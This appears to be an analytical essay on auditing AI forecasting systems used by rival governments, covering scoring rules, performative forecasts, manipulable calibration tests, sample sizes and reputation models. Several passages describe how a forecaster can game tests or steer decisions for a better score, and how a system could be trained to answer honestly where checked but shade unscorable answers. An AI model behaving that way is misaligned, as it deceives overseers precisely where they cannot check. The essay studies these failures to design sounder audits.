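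Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic way of picking a winner can make honesty strictly the best strategy, so they use a lottery. With two forecasters and one event, each forecaster's probability of winning is one half plus half the amount by which its Brier score is better than the other's. Ann expects to win 50.5% of the time if she says 0.8 and 49.4% if she says 0.95. When there are many events, they run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster's chance of getting the prize approaches 1 as events are added. But honesty is guaranteed only if news about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others, which is rarely true of events such as a border clash and a change in the oil price.

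Replacing the prize with a pass mark would bring back the same problem. Suppose a system passes with an average Brier score of 0.2 or less over ten questions, and it regards every one as a coin toss. Honest forecasts of 0.5 score 0.25 and always fail. Forecasts of 0.6 pass about one time in 18. To avoid this, the agreement should make the consequences change gradually with the score.

### Forecasts that change events

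A forecast is performative if making it changes the chance of the event. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability *r* of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run then becomes

*r* − 1.5(*r* − 0.1)(*r* − 0.6)(*r* − 0.9).

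Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all honest, because the probability of a bank run ends up equal to the forecast. But none of them gets the best expected Brier score. Forecasting 0.1 or 0.9 gives 0.09, while forecasting 1 gives a lower, better score of 0.054 because it makes the run 94.6% likely. A system optimizing only its score would forecast a run with certainty and very probably cause one. In simulations of simpler cases, Oesterheld and colleagues often found gaps of more than 5 to 10 percentage points between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability.

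If the forecasts stay sealed until every event has settled, the auditor can't act on them and change the outcomes. The system's own government could still do so, which is another reason to prefer questions about neutral countries.

Some performative questions, in which the forecast affects the outcome, have no honest answer. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified case in which a government orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid wave exceeds one half. The order prevents the wave, and without it the wave comes, so every forecast is wrong. The solution is to ask for two forecasts, one assuming distancing and one assuming none. Both questions have honest answers because the forecast affects the epidemic only through the government's response, which each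 question now specifies.

The government will choose only one response, so only the forecast for that response gets a score. Boeken and colleagues illustrate the problem this creates with an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm, who first analysed it in 2010. Suppose that action A has a 0.5 chance of a good result and action B has a 0.25 chance, and the decision maker picks whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker picks A and the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25. If it falsely reports 0.2 for A, the decision maker picks B, nobody checks the forecast for A, and the forecaster expects a better score of 0.19. The forecaster has no outside stake in the decision and steers it only because B is easier to predict.

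*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) removes this incentive by making two forecasters compete. Each one's reward is its own score minus the other's. Steering towards B improves both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains. If the forecasters disagree about an action, the decision maker uses the more favourable forecast. Understating a good action then has no effect as long as the other forecaster is honest about it, and overstating a bad one leads to a test that the exaggerator loses. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and both forecasts for it are honest. In a toy simulation with eight actions, systems trained without competition learned to steer and became less accurate about the actions as a whole, while systems trained to compete did neither.

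The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities and that each responds optimally to the other. Red's and Blue's systems would not meet these assumptions, because each has secret intelligence that the other lacks. Two copies of Red's system would have the same information, but also the same owner. If both distorted their forecasts in the same way, their scores would cancel out, and Red would get any outside benefit of the distortion without a penalty. Joint scoring can stop a system from steering events to improve its score, but it doesn't stop a government from lying for other reasons.

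### Forecasts about actions nobody takes

Many strategic questions are conditional, like the earlier one about whether Red would fire back if Blue destroyed one of Red's radars. If Blue never attacks, nobody can score the forecast, and π is zero no matter how good the scoring rule is.

Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can avoid this problem. Take two systems that agree on everything except the chance of retaliation, which one puts at 0.1 and the other at 0.9. If Blue is certain not to attack, any given set of reports has the same expected score for both systems, so a set that is best for one is also best for the other. That set can't be honest for both. To make honesty strictly best in every case, the decision maker has to give every action some chance of being chosen, then divide each score by the chance of the action it took, as with the spot checks. For example, a company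 choosing between solar and wind power could pick wind 1% of the time and multiply the score by 100 when it did.

No state would do this with an attack. If the attack would kill 100,000 people, even a one-in-a-thousand lottery would kill 100 people in expectation, just to get an honest forecast. Blue would probably refuse to attack if the lottery required it, and if Red expected that, π would be zero again. If Red did believe Blue would follow through, it would have a reason to strike first.

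Hudson shows that with competing forecasters, a decision maker can randomise among only the actions it is willing to take and still get honest forecasts for those actions. Blue could randomly choose whether a patrol takes the northern or southern route, and have its system forecast Red's response to each. This would give Red some evidence about what Blue's system expects Red to do, if the system is any good at conditional forecasts, but forecasts about the attack itself would remain unscored.

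### Scores in training and scores in an audit

The audited side consists of two parties, a government and a neural network, and a score affects them differently. The shading formula treats them as a single agent that picks its reports to maximize a payoff. In training, the score is a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to improve it. Language models already learn this way, because the usual penalty for predicting the next word badly is the logarithmic score. In an audit, nobody adjusts the network. The score changes what the auditor believes, and any penalty falls on the government.

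*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) draws a similar distinction, noting that people also want AI systems to be honest in everyday use, where answers earn no reward. An honest forecast in an audit therefore depends on habits the system formed in training. Training on past events should help, because no forecast can change them, so the honest answer scores best. Even so, Hudson lists several ways a system might learn to influence events. For example, it might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or its developers might keep whichever version scored best in live use.

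*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds a fine for forecasters caught misreporting, and finds that a larger fine brings the forecaster's best report closer to the true probability. Chan says it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. A government can at least lose something it values. But the model assumes that the chance of getting caught grows with the gap between the report and the true probability, and an auditor who could measure that gap would have little need for the forecast.

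The amounts λ and *b* therefore belong to the government, which can act on them before it freezes the system. It could train the system to answer honestly where π is high and to shade its answers where π is zero. By the shading formula, this selective bias is the most advantageous policy for any government with an outside stake in the unscorable questions and little stake in the others. The government would lose nothing from the honest answers, and they would make the dishonest ones more believable.

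## Choosing the test and the number of events

After the forecasts are sealed and the events are settled, the two sides still need a rule for deciding whether the forecasts were any good. A forecaster can pass the seemingly natural test, calibration, without knowing anything about the events. That test checks whether, for example, events given a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time.

### Passing a calibration test in ignorance

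Suppose the auditor uses a very weak test that checks only whether the average forecast is close to the fraction of events that happened. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes a forecaster that can pass this test without knowing anything about the events. It keeps a running total of its forecasts minus the outcomes, and forecasts 0.5 when the total is zero, 1 when negative and 0 when positive.

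| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Running total | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

From the second event on, the forecaster repeats the last outcome. The total difference between its forecasts and the outcomes never exceeds 0.5 in either direction, so after 100 events its average forecast is within 0.005 of the observed frequency.

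A full calibration test groups forecasts by their stated probability, so it would catch this forecaster. If the events are coin tosses, half of the forecasts of 1 turn out wrong. But a cleverer forecaster can pass the full test too. Foster and Vohra first published this result in 1998, and their 2011 paper *Calibration* gives a short proof.

The proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the outcomes and wants the calibration error to be large. Suppose first that the opponent must announce the odds of every possible sequence of outcomes in advance. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of the next event from those odds and report it, rounded to the nearest allowed value. Over a long sequence, the calibration error will be close to zero. The minimax theorem implies that in a finite game like this, a player who may randomise can do as well without the announcement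 as with it. So some randomised forecasting method keeps the calibration error close to zero on every sequence, including one picked by the opponent. The forecaster has to randomise because an opponent who could predict each forecast would make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 0.5 and prevent it otherwise.

More demanding calibration tests are not enough. An auditor could check calibration separately on even-numbered events, on events that follow a surprise, or on a random subset. But Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, proves that if the forecaster knows how the auditor draws the test, it can pass almost every test the auditor might draw, and that it can pass any countable list of calibration tests at once.

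Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem covers any test, not just a calibration test, that uses only the forecasts and outcomes so far and that rejects a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at most 5% of the time. A forecaster who knows only the test can randomise its forecasts so that it fails barely more than 5% of the time, whatever the outcomes and however long the test runs. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls this line of research "strategic hypothesis testing".

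The theorem threatens an audit only when the audit runs in rounds, with new forecasts made after old events have settled. The trick needs this feedback because the forecaster has to see its past errors in order to offset them. If both sides seal every forecast on 1 March and the first event settles in April, the forecaster has no past errors to work from. The system could still pass a calibration test by reporting the base rate, as system A did in the earlier example, but it would at least have to know the base rate.

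Passing a test in ignorance may also take too much computation. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Fortnow and Vohra that treats the outcomes as a large number followed by its factors. To pass it without knowing the factors in advance, a forecaster would have to factor large numbers quickly, and nobody knows how to do that on an ordinary computer. Calibration tests don't offer this protection, since some procedures for staying calibrated are extremely simple, as Foster and Hart (2023) note in *Calibeating*.

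### Asking for the whole theory

Some tests escape the theorem by requiring the forecaster to hand over a complete theory at the start, meaning a function that gives a probability for the next event after every possible history. The tester can then use forecasts for histories that never occurred. Dekel and Feinberg found the first such test in 2006. It assigns each theory a set of outcome sequences to which that theory gives probability one and almost every other theory gives probability zero. A theory fails if the outcomes fall outside its set. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct another test that rarely rejects the truth and that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. These tests are not practical, though. Foster and Vohra warn that even a version that fails ignorant forecasters in finite time may need an enormous number of events.

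A frozen model with fixed inputs comes close to being a complete theory, although this is an inference, because the literature on testing experts does not cover neural networks. If the weights, instructions, archive and random numbers are all fixed, the model returns one probability for any history entered into it. An auditor with supervised access to the frozen copy could therefore check, after the audit, what it would have forecast if earlier events had gone the other way.

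This would expose the trick described above. Suppose the audit runs in monthly rounds and the system forecasts a neutral central bank's interest rate in May. The auditor reruns that forecast with a false record in which April's protests in Niger fell instead of rising. A system that treats the protests and the interest rate as unrelated should give the same probability. A system that is offsetting its past errors has to change its answer, because the answer depends on the running total of those errors.

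The match with the theory is imperfect. The tests that escape the theorem use the whole function, but an auditor can only sample it. A capable model might also recognise the false record and answer as an honest forecaster would. And the function covers only the inputs in the archive, not secret intelligence.

### Why the score needs a comparison

Foster and Hart conclude that auditors should judge expertise by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. The forecaster that repeats the last outcome would score 0.5 on coin tosses, twice as bad as saying 0.5 every time. Statistical correction can repair calibration but not discrimination, and Foster and Hart prove that this can be done even while forecasts are still coming in. The method replaces each forecast with how often events happened when the system made the same forecast before. In the long run this removes the calibration error from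 the Brier score, whatever the outcomes are. A government could add this correction to its system, and the resulting forecasts would be better calibrated than the system's own.

A Brier score has no natural pass mark, so the audit needs a reference forecaster. Foster and Vohra point out that the best achievable score depends on how unpredictable the events are, which the auditor does not know beforehand.

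Some theory supports comparing forecasters. Foster and Vohra report a result by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify it after a fixed number of events, with any reliability the tester wants. But if the audited side knows the reference forecasts in advance, it can game this test like any other known test. Olszewski and Sandroni also showed that if neither forecaster knows the true probabilities, each can produce false forecasts that pass. So the reference forecasts have to be good, and the audited side must not see them before it seals its own.

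### Copying the market

A prediction market's price is good but public. A system that copies it will match the reference exactly and tell the auditor nothing about its own world model. If *q* is the true probability, *b* the price and *r* the system's report, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that the difference between the two Brier scores on one question has a variance of

4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *r*)².

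When *r* equals *b*, both the difference and its variance are zero, so a thousand copied forecasts carry no more information than one.

Copying the market price can still produce a high score on a leaderboard. ForecastBench, the public test described earlier, shows forecasters a market price that is ten days old by the time they answer. It reports scores on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 0.5 scores 50. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the site's open data, Dominus (2026) calculated that submitting the price unchanged would score 70.93. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which have no search tools, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Almost all of their apparent knowledge of these questions came from the price, and they would have scored higher by repeating it. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw.

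More capable systems may also rely on prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market and said it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this criticism. Dominus adds that a forecast close to the price does not show how the system arrived at it. The system may have used the price it was shown or looked up a newer one, and outside entrants do not publish their prompts.

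An audit can avoid the ambiguity by using questions that have no market, or by leaving prices out of the archive that both systems read. The auditor can still compare the forecasts with market prices afterwards, but the prices have to be from the same time as the forecasts. Dominus found that prices on the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.0767, against 0.0843 for prices ten days earlier. That gap of 0.0076 is larger than the best edge over the market among the five models in Foresight Arena, which was 0.0049. A reference forecaster with ten more days of news could make an equally skilled system look worse.

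### People or machines as the reference

Until recently an auditor would have chosen the best human forecasters as the reference. During 2026 AI systems roughly caught up with them. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which no AI had done before. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* adds that other AIs came second and fifth. These systems are mostly specialised, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general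 models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind.

Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench compares current AI systems with superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024, and mostly worked alone. The Forecasting Research Institute has acknowledged the problem and announced a new human round for the autumn. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says a fair contest must give both sides the same questions, time, rules and information. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likewise compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

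Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments partly address this objection by comparing a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems each season. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

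An auditor gives up little accuracy by using AI as the reference, and gains a forecaster that can answer a thousand questions in a day. A small team of strong systems is probably better than a large one. Wilson found that a team of all 274 AI entrants trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, far more than the top ten did. But each side's most convenient reference is its own AI, which may have the same faults as the system it is checking.

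### Errors that both systems share

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models for forecasts on 568 settled Metaculus questions. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes.

| Forecaster | Average signed error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.118 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet | +0.071 | 0.161 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.140 | 0.182 |
| Metaculus crowd | not reported | 0.084 |

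Suppose Blue relied on GPT-4o and used it to audit a Gemini model that advised Red. The two models' Brier scores differ by 0.001 and their average errors by 0.022. Blue would correctly conclude that Red's system was about as good as its own, but might not notice that both overstate the chance of a typical event by more than ten percentage points. If the events were treaty breaches, each side might be reassured by the other's score, and both might arm because they overestimated the chance of a breach.

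Spiro also reports that the errors of the three models were highly correlated, at 0.74 to 0.82 for each pair, and treats the models as nearly a single source. The correlation is weaker evidence of a common bias than it seems, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and each reports 0.5 plus its own random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If half the events happen, the outcomes contribute a variance of 0.25 to both sets of errors and the noise adds 0.0225 to each. The correlation is then 0.25/0.2725, or 0.92, although the forecasters share no mistaken belief. The matching signs in the table are better evidence of a common bias. Current models may not have the same bias, since GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are far behind them, but models that learn from similar text could easily share others.

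Using a human crowd doesn't entirely solve this. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release the crowd's errors across five subject areas followed a pattern similar to the models' errors, though five areas are too few to establish much. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

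An auditor should test the system's forecasts against the outcomes directly as well as against a reference, because the outcomes don't share anyone's bias.

### How many events it takes

The direct test for bias adds up the forecasts, subtracts the number of events that happened and divides by *n*, the number of events. If the system is unbiased, the result should be close to zero. If the events are independent and each has true probability *p*, the standard error of the result (the typical size of its chance variation) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

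Two conventions determine how large *n* has to be. At 5% significance, the auditor accuses an unbiased system no more than one time in twenty, which means ignoring anything within 1.96 standard errors of zero. For 80% power, meaning that it catches a biased system four times out of five, the true bias has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that limit. To detect a bias of δ, the auditor therefore needs

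*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*)/δ².

When *p* is near 0.5, this comes to 1.96/δ². (It is a coincidence that 1.96 appears again.) It takes 196 events to detect a bias of 0.10 and 784 to detect a bias of 0.05.

Comparing Brier scores takes about four times as many. Suppose an unbiased reference reports *p* and the system reports *p* + δ. On a question with outcome *x*, the system's score is worse by

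δ² + 2δ(*p* − *x*).

This gap averages only δ², but its standard deviation is about δ when *p* is near 0.5. The same reasoning as before gives *n* = 7.84/δ².

| Bias (δ) | Events for the direct test | Events for a Brier comparison | Average gap in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 49 | 196 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 196 | 784 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 784 | 3,136 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 19,600 | 78,400 | 0.0001 |

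The Brier comparison is still worth doing because it can detect errors that cancel out in the total. System C in the earlier example forecast 34 breaches in total, and 30 happened. If the true probabilities are the ones B stated, 0.9 and 0.15, the number of breaches has a standard error of about 3.5, so the direct test doesn't detect an error. Yet C's forecasts were 0.2 too low on 20 sites and 0.1 too high on the other 80. Its Brier score was 0.016 worse than B's. Under the same true probabilities, that gap has a standard error of 0.0083, which puts it about 1.92 standard errors from zero, just short of the 1.96 needed.

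Nechepurenko and Shuvalov made a similar calculation for Foresight Arena. They assumed that a system's forecasts typically differ from the market price by 0.15, and used a one-sided test, which looks only for systems that are better than the market. Detecting an edge of 0.02 in Brier score then takes 348 predictions, an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392, and an edge of 0.005 takes 5,567. The live run had about 350 predictions per model, and the best model's edge was 0.0049 with a standard error of 0.0036, so the run could not show that any of the five models was better than the market.

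Rival governments may want stricter standards, since a false accusation could wreck a treaty and a missed bias could be worse. Detecting a bias of 0.10 with 1% significance and 95% power takes about 445 events instead of 196. A system that passes the test may still be biased. Even if the measured bias over 196 events is zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to +0.07. The system could therefore believe 0.25 where 0.19 is right, which would lead it to arm by mistake in the earlier example.

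Errors in forecasts of rare events are even harder to detect. If the true chance of an event is 1% and the system reports 2%, the auditor needs around a thousand such events to detect the difference, and only about ten of them would happen. A system could report twice the true chance of every surprise attack on the list and go undetected in any audit of realistic size.

### Biases that affect only some questions

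These numbers assume that the bias affects every question, but a selective bias affects only some. Suppose a system overstates the probability by 0.20 on questions about the use of force, which make up 5% of the pool, and is unbiased on the rest. The average bias across the pool is then 0.01, so the auditor needs about 19,600 events for the direct test. If the auditor tests the questions about force separately, 49 events are enough.

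A random draw from the whole pool would need 980 events to yield those 49. Sorting the pool into groups beforehand and drawing a fixed number from each takes far fewer. The sides should pick groups as close as possible to the strategic questions that worry them, such as clashes between other states or mobilisations by neutral ones. This works only for groups that have outcomes.

Testing many groups creates false alarms. If the auditor tests 20 groups at 5% significance and the system is unbiased in all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each group is then tested at 0.25%, which raises the number of events needed per group to detect a bias of 0.20 from 49 to about 93. The whole audit then needs about 1,870 events.

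Dominus tested whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the price they saw. Most were clearly worse than the price, but about 90 could plausibly have been neither better nor worse, and luck alone would make about two of these look significantly better. Before any correction for the number of tests, two did look significantly better, Cassi AI's system (*p* = 0.004) and the superforecasters (*p* = 0.017). The *p*-value is the chance of a result at least this good if there is no real edge. After correction, neither result was significant. Dominus still takes them seriously because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis, and a test that someone names in advance needs no correction for the others the analyst might have tried.

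An auditor can seal a short list of the groups it will test, just as it seals forecasts, and open the list once the events have settled. Red then can't prepare for those groups in particular, and Blue can't search through hundreds of subsets for one that makes Red look dishonest. Lehrer's theorem still applies, because a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones. But the secrecy does make it harder for a government to train its system to be honest only on the questions someone will check.

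### When one crisis settles many questions

All these numbers also depend on events being independent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov consider this assumption reasonable for markets on varied topics. It is less reasonable for security events, since a single border war could determine the answers to questions about troop movements, oil prices, refugees and a ceasefire. If the system misjudges the war, it gets all four wrong, but the auditor has learned about only one mistake.

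Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If the events come in clusters of *m*, and the outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, then *n* events are worth only

*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 200 questions about 20 crises, with ten questions on each crisis and a correlation of 0.3. They are worth 200/3.7, or 54 independent events. The smallest bias that the direct test can reliably detect rises from 0.10 to 0.19. If every event in the pool had a correlation of just 0.1 with every other, no number of events would be worth more than ten independent ones. Twenty questions about twenty unrelated countries can therefore be more informative than a hundred about one region.

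Running the audit in rounds helps with this problem. If the system makes each forecast after learning how the earlier events turned out, and its probabilities are right, its errors are uncorrelated even when the events are closely linked, because each forecast already takes the earlier outcomes into account. Foster and Vohra use this argument in their proof. But rounds also give an ignorant forecaster the feedback it needs to game the test. Sealing all the forecasts at once removes that feedback but leaves the correlations in place. A sensible compromise is to have a few rounds, ask about unrelated events within each one, and rerun some forecasts on false records to look for gaming.

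### Betting against the forecasts

An auditor that receives results month by month will want to look at them before the end. With the tests above, each look adds another chance of a false alarm, and an auditor that keeps checking until the result is significant will eventually accuse almost any system. The sides could agree to test only once, on the last day, but then Blue might hold strong evidence of bias for months without using it.

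A betting test lets the auditor look whenever it likes. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against each forecast at the odds the forecast implies. Suppose the system reports *r* and the auditor thinks the probability is *q*. Then the auditor's wealth is multiplied by

*q*/*r* if the event happens, and by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*) if it does not.

If the system's probabilities are right, these bets are fair and the auditor's expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a gambler making fair bets ever reaches 20 times the starting stake is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore reject the forecasts as soon as its wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of false accusation, no matter how often it checked its wealth or how long the audit ran.

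Suppose the system says 0.6 for a series of events whose true probability is 0.5, and the auditor bets on 0.5. Each event that happens multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.83, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 1.25. The logarithm of the auditor's wealth grows by 0.0204 per event on average, so it typically takes about 150 events for the wealth to reach 20, which is comparable to the fixed test. A larger bias ends the audit sooner. The logarithm of the auditor's wealth also equals the system's total logarithmic penalty minus the auditor's own. A betting test therefore compares the system with a reference forecaster under the logarithmic rule, with the auditor's betting probabilities as the reference. Foster and Vohra describe similar tests in finance, where a money manager can show skill by beating what would otherwise be a fair game.

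The auditor can also test several suspicions at once by dividing its stake into 20 equal parts and betting each part on a bias in a different group of questions. For one part alone to bring the total to 20 times the original stake, it must grow 400-fold. For a bias of 0.20 on events with probability 0.5, that takes about 69 events in the group, compared with 34 if the auditor had bet its whole stake on that group.

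The auditor has to keep its bets secret until the system has committed to its forecasts. If Red knew that Blue would bet on 0.5, its system could report 0.5, and Blue's wealth would never change. The bets are also fair only if each forecast accounts for the events that have already settled. A forecast of 0.3 from March may be badly out of date by June, and Blue could profit by betting on the news, even though the system was right in March.

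A betting test can reject a system's forecasts but can't confirm that they are right. Blue's wealth may stay near 1 because Red's probabilities are right, or because Blue's system shares Red's bias, so Blue never bets against it.

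## What a good score implies for questions no one can score

Suppose Red's system has passed every test so far, and Blue wants to know whether it can trust the system's forecasts about retaliation. Two versions of the system could give the same answer to every scorable question but different answers when asked whether Red would fire back if Blue destroyed one of its radars. Both believe the probability is 0.3. The first reports 0.3, but the second reports 0.9 because Red's government wants to look resolute. Their scored records are identical, so the record gives Blue no evidence about which version it is dealing with.

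In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a general version of this for tests of whether an AI system has the objectives its developers intended. If two hypotheses about a system imply the same behaviour in every situation the test covers, no procedure that uses only the test results can do better than guessing between them. This is because the probability of a whole test record is the product of the probabilities of the separate answers, and those probabilities are the same under both hypotheses. Going from 200 events to 20,000 therefore helps only if the new events include one on which the two hypotheses imply different answers.

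### What a pass does to the odds

A pass can still be worth a lot, because it counts against other hypotheses. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance it gave to the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that before the audit Blue thinks Red's system is 60% likely to be honest and competent, 30% likely to be incompetent, and 10% likely to be competent with a selective bias. (These numbers are only for illustration.) An incompetent system has a 10% chance of passing and the other two have a 95% chance each. The overall chance of a pass is

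0.60 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.695,

and dividing each term by 0.695 gives Blue's new probabilities. The last column adds a second, independent audit with the same chances.

| Red's system | Before | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 60% | 82.0% | 85.3% |
| Incompetent | 30% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| Competent, selectively biased | 10% | 13.7% | 14.2% |

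The chance that something is wrong with the system falls from 40% to 18% after one pass, which might be enough to justify the audit. But nearly all of the improvement comes from ruling out incompetence. The odds that the system is honest rather than biased stay at 6 to 1. Selective bias becomes more likely after a pass, because biased systems usually pass, as honest ones do. The probability that the system is honest can't rise above six in seven, or about 86%, however many audits it passes.

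A failed audit would cut the probability of selective bias to 1.6%, because failure is strong evidence of incompetence. To change the odds between an honest system and a biased one, Blue needs evidence that the two would produce at different rates. Coherence tests, which compare a system's answers with each other instead of with outcomes, might provide it.

Blue should also ask whether 10% is still the right prior probability of selective bias once Red knows about the audit. A government that wanted to mislead Blue could bias every answer if there were no audit, but under an audit it does better to bias only the answers that nobody can score, as the shading formula showed. If this moves ten percentage points of prior probability from honest to selectively biased, the chance of selective bias after a pass is 27% instead of 14%.

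### Why an enemy tells the truth for a while

In the Bayes example, selective bias is a fixed trait, but a government can choose when to lie. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies a listener who must decide whether to trust an adviser with unknown motives. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The listener can tell which only from the adviser's conduct, so the adviser becomes credible by giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy therefore has a reason to tell the truth at first, because the listener will act on a later lie only if the earlier advice was good.

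A simplified example shows when the enemy would lie. Suppose Red's system advises Blue once a month, and the outcome always exposes a lie, after which Blue stops listening. A believed lie is worth 1 to Red in each of the first eleven months and 50 in the twelfth. Lying immediately gains Red 1. Waiting until the twelfth month gains it 50, which is worth about 45 today if Red discounts the future at 1% a month. An enemy would therefore advise Blue honestly for eleven months and then lie. More generally, it lies when the gain from deceiving Blue today exceeds the value of keeping its credibility for later.

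*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) describes a related case in which the listener knows all this and still can't prevent it. A board fills a post five times. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each term. A second candidate is worth 1 when following the policy the board likes and 0 otherwise, and the board sees a one-in-three chance that this candidate shares its preference. The board would pick the safe candidate if there were only one term, but with five it picks the second candidate for the first four. If the second candidate secretly prefers the other policy, they hide this for three terms, follow the board's policy with probability one half in the fourth, and follow their own preference in the fifth.

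After three terms of good behaviour, the board's estimate is still one in three, because both kinds of candidate would have behaved the same way. The estimate can change only in the fourth term, when it rises to one half if the candidate behaves well where a false friend might not have. The board still benefits from the first three terms, just as Blue would benefit from accurate forecasts while an enemy was building its reputation.

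Blue has less protection in an audit than the person being advised has in these models. The adviser in the models risks exposure with every lie, but nobody will ever expose a lie about an attack that never comes. Red can therefore lie on such questions from the first day without losing credibility, so it doesn't have to choose when to sacrifice its credibility for a lie.

Even on scorable questions, exposing a dishonest forecaster can take a long time. An outcome can't prove that a forecast of 0.3 was a lie, because events with a probability of 0.3 sometimes happen. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information and find that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out.

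Blue may not learn more by repeatedly questioning the system about retaliation as new intelligence comes in, even if it gets an infinite number of answers. Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) show why in *Bayesian Doublespeak*. In their example, a sender receives a stream of signals about a yes-or-no question, each 75% accurate. An honest sender passes them on, and a malevolent one reverses them. If 75% of the messages are "yes", either the answer is yes and the sender is honest, or the answer is no and the sender is malevolent. A listener who starts with odds of 6 to 1 that the sender is honest, and has no other information about the answer, ends up 86% sure of "yes" and can never get surer. Cheng and Hsiaw find that a sender's concern for its reputation can end this kind of deception, but an option to pay for fact-checking does not, and Blue couldn't fact-check answers about a hypothetical attack anyway.

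Concern for reputation can also make an honest adviser lie. Morris (1997) describes a social scientist who is not racist but whose honest advice on one issue matches what many racists recommend. Giving that advice would make the policymaker trust the scientist less in future, so the scientist may withhold it. Similarly, Red's system might honestly expect Red to retaliate, but a bluffing government would report the same forecast. An honest Red might therefore lower the forecast to protect its credibility on later questions. Morris finds that if the current decision matters little enough compared with the adviser's reputation, the policymaker learns nothing from the advice.

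### Starting with small stakes

One possible defence against an enemy that waits is to begin with decisions that matter little and raise the stakes as trust grows. Economists have studied this approach. A grant summary on Grantome gives treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals as examples, and suggests that a party with no interest in lasting cooperation may cheat early, when cheating does little damage. In the model of *Starting Small and Commitment*, the partners' dealings grow over time, good and bad types separate quickly, and two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, report that experiments by Andreoni and Samuelson supported starting small in a game played twice.

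The stakes have to rise slowly, or an enemy will wait for the big decision. Suppose a lie at stake *s* earns the enemy *s*, an honest answer costs it *cs*, and it values a gain in the next round at a fraction *d* of a gain now. If the next stake is *s*′, waiting one round earns −*cs* + *ds*′. The enemy lies now if

*s*′/*s* < (1 + *c*)/*d*.

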